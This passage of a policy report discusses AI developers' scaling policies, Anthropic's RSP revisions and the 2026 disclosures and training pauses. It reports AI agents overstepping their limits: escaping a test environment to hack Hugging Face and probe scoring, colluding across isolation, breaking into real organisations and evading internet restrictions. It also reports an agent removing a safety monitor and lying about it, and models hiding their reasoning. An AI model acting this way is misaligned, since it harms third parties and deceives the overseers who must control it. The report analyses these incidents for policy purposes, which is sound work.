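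The measures most likely to win the support of that many Republicans are fairly modest. The same plan mentions tighter security for model files, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports to Congress and possibly kill switches. Most of these would give outsiders more information or improve how well developers guard their models. A general power to stop a training run is more ambitious. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* lists it among Amodei's requests to Congress, but the measures that lawmakers were trying to attach to the year's defence bill instead concerned exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

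## Developers' policies, from promised pauses to risk reports

California law can hold a large developer to the promises in its safety framework, so their wording matters. Anthropic appeared to promise in 2023 that it would stop if it could not make a dangerous model safe, but by 2026 it mostly promised to explain why it was continuing.

### What to do when rivals carry on

METR, which tests frontier models, helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023. In its introduction to the idea, METR addressed the risk that careful developers would slow down and careless ones would overtake them. It suggested that developers include an escape clause that would let them continue despite the danger if rivals did not hold back.

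A developer could use the clause only if it believed that the risks from other companies' scaling (training ever more capable models) were unacceptably high, and only after it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It then had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It had to state clearly that the catastrophic risks were immediate and came partly from its own systems, and accept accountability for going ahead. Meanwhile, it would keep working with the authorities on limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

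Under this clause, the water-plant company would have to do more than send its test records to the cybersecurity agency if it kept training. It would also have to tell the agency and its own directors and engineers that the training was unsafe. This would leave little opportunity for responsibility laundering, because the company would be admitting what it was doing and asking to be stopped along with everyone else. But the clause doesn't cover what happens if the authorities do nothing, in which case the developer presumably carries on.

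In coordinated pausing, other developers stop when one does. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to make this work: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor who tests everyone's models, or a law that requires both testing and pausing. A company that uses METR's clause is announcing that no such method has worked.

A third proposal would send warnings to the people who can build defences. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues, proposed an early-warning system for AI capabilities that have both useful and harmful applications. "Finders", such as developers and outside researchers, would send their evidence to a "coordinator", which would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can analyse the danger and respond. The system is meant to shorten the "defense gap", the time between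 the emergence of a dangerous capability and the development of defences against it.

Suppose rivals will have the water-plant skill in six months and the utilities need nine months to replace their control systems. If the company reports the skill at once, the utilities will be exposed to the rivals' models for three months, and a two-month delay in reporting would extend that to five. A coordinator would also help with the bystander problem, since one office would be responsible for making sure somebody responded. But the proposal is a design for disclosure, so its effectiveness depends on how well defenders can act, and a developer could follow it faithfully without pausing anything.

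### Anthropic's implied promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would need a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* quotes the company's later description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause training and release if the safeguards were not ready.

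The first version already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund describe how the second version, in October 2024, widened this exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, which could easily happen in an ordinary year of competition. If Anthropic did so, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

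The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic's staff seem to have talked about the policy as if it were not there. One critic recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP prevented the company from backing out of its commitments later. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 rewrite, accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

Anthropic could also change the standards it had to meet. On 14 May 2025 it amended its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month. Its reason was that the biological threats in question would come from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and hardly at all from the few employees able to steal a model. Even if that reasoning is sound, a promise to stop unless safeguards meet a standard is weaker when the company can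 change the standard, and Anthropic narrowed this one just before it needed to comply.

Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 requirements at a reasonable cost, so nobody found out whether it would have paused if it had failed to meet them.

### Version 3.0

The rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) bases the change on a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if one company pauses development to improve its safeguards, the companies with the weakest protections determine how fast development proceeds, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

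The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument at each threshold that its systems will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will campaign for these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve what it calls a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least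 as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the situation developers usually have in mind when they argue against pausing, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless.

A surprising capability may fall outside the policy, because any list of dangers written in advance will be weakest against capabilities that nobody expected. Version 3.0 lists four: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new types, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and automated research. According to Williams and Freund, the previous version had cyber operations under "active assessment", and the new one drops the reference without explanation. The water-plant code would therefore cross no threshold, regardless of how much damage it could do. The four dangers are only a minimum, so Anthropic could add cyberattacks at any time, and it has to explain how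 it chooses which threats to assess.

### What a Risk Report has to contain

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that only its staff use. In each report, the company has to explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks, which an ordinary capability report doesn't address.

The requirements increase if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk, and defends its decision to continue partly by pointing to its rivals. The policy calls this second step marginal risk analysis, meaning an argument that Anthropic's own systems add relatively little to a danger that other companies' systems create anyway. The report must then also cover:

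- how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with its competitors', as far as it knows;
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or of advancing further;
- what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report along with the chief executive. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors.

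METR's escape clause was stricter in some respects. It required a developer to have exhausted its other options, whereas Anthropic has to describe its lobbying but does not have to do any particular amount. Anthropic also does not have to state that its scaling is unsafe, though it promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. But Risk Reports are public, while METR's clause required a developer to tell only its employees, its board and the authorities.

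Outside review is compulsory only if a Risk Report both covers a highly capable model and omits so much that a reader could not judge whether its conclusions are right. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost everything and can publish their criticisms, but they cannot delay anything. Anthropic sends them the report up to a week after its board receives it and asks for comments within 30 days, so the board could well decide before the reviewers finish.

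### Five months of amendments

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. The table lists the changes that affect pausing or disclosure, based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it; clarifies the threshold for automated research |
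| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust ask for an outside review, and requires its approval of the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; revises the rules for updates between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Makes Anthropic reveal where it has cut the public version; lets a report's coverage end up to 30 days before publication; guarantees the uncut report to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance received it |

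Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy says the company "would strongly consider" a pause in cases the policy doesn't cover, but Anthropic (2026) explained on its page of updates that it was already free to do that. The change in version 3.2 matters more, because it lets someone other than the chief executive send a report out for review before a model counts as highly capable.

That definition became more exact and remained very demanding. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, the company would have to see or expect a year that multiplied it by 81. Version 3.4 adds that the threshold depends on the total speed of progress.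 If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools have restored that rate, Anthropic has not crossed the threshold, even though AI accounts for half the progress.

The timing rules allow long delays. If Anthropic's staff discover a surprising capability the day after a report's coverage ends, the report can appear a month later without mentioning it. The next one may come six months after that, so the public could wait seven months. Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days if the finding means that a model in internal use is significantly more dangerous than earlier ones, but by version 3.4 this applied only to dangers from misaligned AI or automated research. A public launch of a much more capable model also requires an analysis. A skill like the water-plant code, in a model that only employees use, could easily meet neither condition, and the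 company's rivals would have the same skill before this policy required it to tell anyone.

### Karnofsky's case for dropping the promise

Karnofsky has given the fullest defence of version 3.0. He is not neutral, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. However, he presents his views as his own and is unusually frank about what went wrong.

He never thought that scaling policies would lead one company to pause alone. When he worked on the idea with METR, he wanted to make companies treat safeguards as urgent, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thought that none of these goals required a threat to stop training, and that the promise to pause became harmful as models improved.

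Part of his argument concerns what he calls the grey zone, in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models would be of little use to someone making a biological weapon. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that they would be useful. Anthropic (2026) described the same difficulty when it announced version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not conclude that the risk was low, but passing these tests does not prove that a novice could make a weapon in a laboratory. A long laboratory trial that the company supported to find out gave ambiguous results. More powerful models are also available by the time such a study is finished.

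The early policies were based on the assumption that a developer would cross a clear line and could then use the evidence to rally governments. Karnofsky now thinks there is a wide gap between the point where a company becomes worried and the point where it can persuade anyone else.

He also argues that the promise distorted the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed thieves at that point, and he saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have done enormous damage to the company and, he believed, very little good for the public. He felt heavy pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous skills, or that the safeguards were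 on course. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he did not want to rely on people continuing to resist that pressure.

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating research. Anthropic acknowledged on its page of updates that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". One would expect motivated reasoning when a judgement is subjective and the unwelcome answer would be very expensive for the company.

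Karnofsky proposes that a finding of high risk should not automatically force the company to stop, so that the people who write the Risk Report can describe the risk as they see it. Rules that require a pause after every finding also discourage testing, because any test could lead to a pause.

He has some evidence that publication changes behaviour without the threat of a pause. In 2025 Anthropic published a long account of its ASL-3 safeguards. Afterwards, when staff wanted to exempt a customer from a filter or change how the filters worked, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain this in its next update. This is weak evidence because it is an insider's anecdote, but it fits the experiments in which people behaved better when they knew in advance they would have to disclose a choice.

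He also expects that if Anthropic had paused alone in the political climate of early 2026, it would have looked deluded and alarmist, while its rivals raised money and hired more easily. He thinks some companies close behind would have seen the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He compares the situation to a contest in which the leader is the most credible person to propose a draw. He can imagine circumstances in which stopping alone would be right, and has written a private document about them. But he doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

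He also did not want to keep the old promise and use the escape clause when the time came. He expected that nobody would do anything in response, and that other developers would conclude they could drop a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Many people imagined instead that using the clause would cause productive public alarm.

### Where the argument is weakest

Ambiguous evidence makes both a pause and a Risk Report less persuasive. If ministers won't act on such evidence when a company has stopped training because of it, they seem even less likely to act on it when the company is still training. A pause at least shows that the company will give something up because of the evidence. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a reason to think that neither would work in early 2026, but it does little to show that disclosure would work better.

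It also leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. The old policy required Anthropic to show that its risks were acceptable before going ahead, so in the grey zone it would have had to wait or find better safeguards. The new policy lets it proceed in the grey zone if it describes the uncertainty honestly, while the people who might be harmed bear the risk. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry still put the burden of proof on the developer, which suggests that the company thinks the old arrangement was right in principle but too burdensome to follow alone.

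The argument about honesty is much stronger. But a company can also separate the finding from the consequence by letting someone who doesn't lose money from a pause decide whether the model has crossed the line. Karnofsky answers that outside review was still an experiment. Few organisations were both expert and independent enough, and an unreasonable reviewer could do great damage by commenting on private information that the company could not discuss in public. That was a fair reason for caution in February, though it is also a reason to build such organisations faster. Some pressure will remain in any case, because a report of high risk would frighten customers and investors even if training continued.

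### What the critics said

Williams and Freund published their assessment through GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, though the views are their own. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect, even if it found the risk unacceptably high and then justified going ahead. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company was worried.

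Critics also worry that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything in exchange. Eleven had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, many of them modelled on it. The critics say Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to cut from its reports. If the problem is that no company can act alone, they add, Anthropic should have been pushing much harder for regulation.

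Critics on online AI safety forums were angrier. Several said that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that the policy was not easy to change, since he had first pushed for the revision in February 2025 and it took a year of hard work. That shows there was friction inside the company, but it would be little comfort to someone who had taken a job at Anthropic, or decided not to campaign against it, because they believed the promise.

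One commenter accused Karnofsky of shirking responsibility and said Amodei had been doing the same about government regulation for a while. On this view, companies partly shape political will, so a leading developer that keeps calling a pause unrealistic helps make it unrealistic, then cites the result as a reason not to pause. Karnofsky had written that nobody could leave the problem to the companies, and another critic wished he had not buried this in the middle of a very long post. A defender of the policy answered that Risk Reports, outside reviewers and public recommendations for the whole industry were ways of inviting others to impose limits. Amodei went further in the autumn and asked for laws that could stop a training run, which partly answers the charge, although he still described a general pause as infeasible.

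Another objection is that the case for continuing assumes a "cautious" developer stays cautious while it keeps up with an "incautious" one. If it trains at the same speed with the same unsolved problems, people have less reason to call it cautious. Anthropic could reply that it still has better safeguards and publishes more, but outsiders need Risk Reports to check this.

Another critic disputed Karnofsky's claim that no regulation had come close to requiring a pause under any circumstances. The critic cited the promise in the EU's code of practice not to continue while the risks are unacceptable. Anthropic's policy would let the company continue even after declaring its risks unacceptable.

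### Why Williams and Freund came round

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the policy and became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and say so. They already thought the company was unlikely to pause. Using the escape clause would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small, even if it was not. They prefer that the company be honest about what it will do.

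Yet dropping the promise doesn't remove that temptation. Marginal risk analysis is the same argument, and a developer writing a Risk Report has just as much reason to exaggerate what its rivals would do. But it now has to write the argument down, and the board and the trust have to approve it if it plays a major part.

They also value the information in the reports, which cover some models that the public can't use. No other frontier developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a serious effort to match a competitor's better one where the cost is comparable. They conclude that whether the change turns out well depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

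They also welcome the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic introduced with version 3.0. Anthropic can miss these goals without having to stop anything. One was to find ways round its biological-weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company achieved this in October, almost three months early. This supports Karnofsky's view that people work better towards a difficult target they can reach than towards one they can't. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged whether it had been met, and better filters address a danger the company was already looking for. Another goal, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), is to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI research.

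Other companies may copy the reports if the reports help Anthropic recruit. Amodei says that when candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could spread a practice that is easy to adopt, but it seems much less likely to spread a long pause in training.

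### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

After Anthropic published its first RSP, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. The 2025 versions of both kept more explicit conditions for stopping than Anthropic's policy now has, though both also had escape clauses.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, and the company must halt further development until it has specified them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.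 This promise to tell the public when it lowers its standards is closer to METR's clause than a routine report is, but it doesn't require OpenAI to call its own work unsafe.

Google DeepMind's framework requires an internal body to accept the case that a model is safe before the model is released. In September 2025 the company extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework is more specific than the others about telling a government. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety that the company has not dealt with, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. The phrase "aims to" leaves the company a good deal of freedom, as does its warning that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

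### A pause that needs no finding

In November 2026, Anthropic made a new kind of promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on future models. This pauses one part of the model's internal use, whether or not anyone has found a danger.

It therefore avoids much of the difficulty that Karnofsky described. No one has to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, so there is less pressure to decide that it hasn't, and the company doesn't need to persuade anybody that the risk is high. Somebody still has to decide which models advance the frontier, but that is easier to check than whether a model could help make a weapon. The pause lasts only two weeks and doesn't stop training, but it gives testers some time to find a surprising capability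 before the model starts helping to build its successor. Anthropic promised the pause without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

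## What followed when AI developers disclosed

Safety frameworks describe what developers intend to do about dangerous findings. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed enough findings and incidents for outsiders to see what the companies did in practice. In most of these cases, disclosure came with some kind of pause.

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but published only a small version. It worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the risks, but two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the model in August, about six months after the announcement.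 OpenAI kept training models and announced the much larger GPT-3 in May 2020.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues attributed Mythos Preview's unplanned skill at breaking into software to general improvements in its programming, reasoning and ability to work without supervision. Anthropic had been tracking such skills, so the strength of this one was probably more surprising than its existence.

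Anthropic announced its findings on 7 April 2026, six weeks after its staff started using an early version of the model. It withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to large companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to organisations that maintain important open-source software. Participants were meant to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Most could do this because they controlled the software and employed people who could write patches. A water utility would benefit only if its suppliers took part or used software that a participant had repaired.

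Governments knew about the model but did not stop it that spring. In June, the US ordered Fable and Mythos taken offline in response to Amazon's warning about a jailbreak, rather than Anthropic's own disclosure two months earlier.

*"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. In a post quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the Tech Trenches blog, which is critical of the company, Amodei said the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". During those months, Anthropic's staff kept using the model, and the company continued work on the next generation.

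This is the most favourable case for disclosing a capability to people who can build defences. Defenders had about two months before Anthropic released Mythos more widely, and about five months before OpenAI gave its highest cyber rating to one of its own models. But they had that time partly because Anthropic paused the release. If Anthropic had published its findings and launched the model on the same day, attackers could have started work at the same time as defenders.

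### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an attacker broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their cyber skills, and moved to contain the agents, according to the technical report it published in August.

Hugging Face could secure its own systems and warn its users, but it could not switch off the agents. OpenAI could switch them off, but for a week after the attack it did not know the agents were responsible, so a policy of prompt disclosure would not have helped during that week.

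OpenAI initially said that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. METR, an outside group, published a much more detailed investigation on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

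OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. The pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. The company also postponed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. OpenAI therefore stopped more after this attack than Anthropic did after finding Mythos Preview's cyber skills, since Anthropic paused only the model's release.

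On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The first of these tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure, though Anthropic may not have known about the break-in for most of that time. It later said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

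The attack on Hugging Face also helped persuade a rival's chief executive to call for restraint. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes that Amodei named the attack in a September essay as one of two developments that had changed his mind about slowing down. The other was that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors. But the call did not immediately slow Anthropic's launches, since the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

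In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack. Such an inquiry can make a company explain its actions but cannot stop it from training a model.

### Astra and the September pause

On 7 August, while the Hugging Face investigation was still under way, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety framework. According to Reuters, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, which it had never given a model before, and two days later it began a limited release. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities, and the public version would refuse advanced cyber requests.

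OpenAI therefore gave the public 27 days' notice before it began the release. Officials had time to ask questions, but the water utilities in our example would have needed far longer to replace their control systems. No US law on AI gave anyone the power to extend the notice period.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that a pre-release version of Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, had carried out simulated attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. The public learned this more than three weeks after Astra's release began. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026).

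OpenAI's broadest pause followed another incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites. Business Standard and the Press Trust of India linked it to the unauthorised internet access.

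OpenAI also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company later said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI decided for itself when the new safeguards were good enough to resume, so outsiders could not set the conditions for restarting, even though they knew why it had stopped.

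In another case OpenAI had the information first. It learned in August of access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reported this to Australia on 10 September. That was 10 to 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out, and possibly longer than the 15 days California allows for incidents covered by its law. Unless Australia had noticed the access itself, it could do nothing until OpenAI reported it, whereas Hugging Face could start protecting itself before OpenAI knew what had happened.

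### A weakness in future encryption

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed a surprising result before it could do any harm. Unreleased Claude models had helped find a new way to attack the mathematics behind two encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, then published four papers on 30 November.

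Encryption relies on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Future quantum computers may be able to solve the problems behind today's most common systems, so the US standards agency, NIST, has chosen replacements, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These two use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Their lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes encryption faster but may help an attacker. The new attack exploits that structure and would need a large quantum computer.

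The attack is faster than earlier ones only on problems far larger than the standards use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(20(log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹²⁸⁰. The new one is faster at n = 8,192, where it takes 2³³⁸⁰ steps and the old one takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become more secure by adding more components of that size, so they never reach sizes at which an attack like this would be faster.

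Twenty-one cryptographers from universities and industry formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such findings. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. The group expects the attack to improve soon, but does not know whether it will ever become practical. It recommends that organisations keep moving to the new standards, because the older systems are much easier for a quantum computer to break. It also wants NIST to prioritise standards with more varied designs.

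This disclosure met most of the conditions for a good warning. The cryptographers could understand and check the papers, and nobody needed an emergency repair. NIST had already chosen a backup standard, HQC, that uses different mathematics. Anthropic did not announce a pause in response to the results, and stopping training would not have made the standards stronger. Other models were also producing relevant mathematics. The review group mentions separate attacks on structured lattices, using ordinary computers, that build on a result from OpenAI.

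The disclosure covered this one result, but whether it also covered the underlying capability is less clear. Models that can find new attacks on encryption may find a practical one next time. The review group asked developers to report which systems they had tried to break, which attempts had failed, and how much effort they had put in. Cryptographers would learn much more about what the models can do from these reports than from a single successful attack.

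### Hints without details

The public heard rumours about the findings before the papers came out. On Saturday 28 November, the Guardian reported that frontier developers were holding back cryptography findings that might threaten the security of the whole internet. The review group added to the speculation by announcing its formation on Sunday, and Anthropic published the papers late on Monday.

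Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, said publicly on Monday that he did not think the results affected Bitcoin or Ethereum. The Block reports that on Tuesday he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure everyone. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, called the results a "nothingburger" that had scared people for no reason.

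Kobeissi's complaint seems fair. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the papers until experts had checked that the attack was impractical, and it could not fully control what journalists heard. But once the rumours started, it could have said that it knew of no practical threat to current systems, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Rumours spread quickly, and even in two days some people may have sold investments or put off security upgrades because of them.

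Mumtaz's criticism is less convincing. A warning about encryption is most useful while the attack is still impractical, because organisations take years to replace their systems. Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, took the results as support for avoiding lattices in Ethereum's future signatures. He noted that attacks that start out wildly impractical often become much easier to carry out. But if companies keep releasing important results after days of rumours about a catastrophe, people may well take the next warning less seriously.

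### OpenAI publishes its training figures

OpenAI's disclosure on 22 November was unusual because it warned about capabilities that nobody had found yet. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text and code after pretraining, the initial stage of training on very large amounts of data. He acknowledged that competitors would learn from the figures where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

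The figures are for log-perplexity, another name for the loss that developers track during training. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) is about as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely options (e^0.99). At 0.76, the number of options falls to 2.1.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test data, which comes from its own code. The company saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models that scored below 0.8. After it switched to a model at about 0.76, it began solving, one after another, long-standing mathematical problems that it had been giving its models for over a year. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki as saying that it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities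 would appear at those levels. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI "may not be testing for them today".

He proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed it until they had better ways to monitor their models. They would then agree on the next limit. This would amount to a coordinated pause with the trigger set in advance. But the limit was meant to be industry-wide, and no other developer had publicly agreed to it when OpenAI published the figures, so OpenAI did not pause any work.

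The measure also has technical problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the words into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, and the second model appears much closer to the limit. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but they would still have to agree on the text.

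Loss after pretraining also doesn't measure what a model learns later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed it.

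Observers still welcomed the openness. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Nobody yet knows how rivals will use the figures. OpenAI said on 30 November that it would keep publishing them, which brings them closer than a single announcement to the regular progress reports that Fudenberg and Koh favour.

### What employees told a reporter

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, the public learned about unreleased models through unauthorized disclosures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. According to the sources, some models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden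 their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it.

Some employees wanted to stop training new models. Others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell products built on them, which would pause only the release of models. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

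Lawmakers responded quickly but could do little immediately. Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act. The new Congress would not meet until January.

Anonymous sources are hard to check, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to reporters. But Amodei confirmed part of the story six days later, when he wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Without the employees, the public would have had only the companies' descriptions of the internal debate.

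### Anthropic's six-week delay

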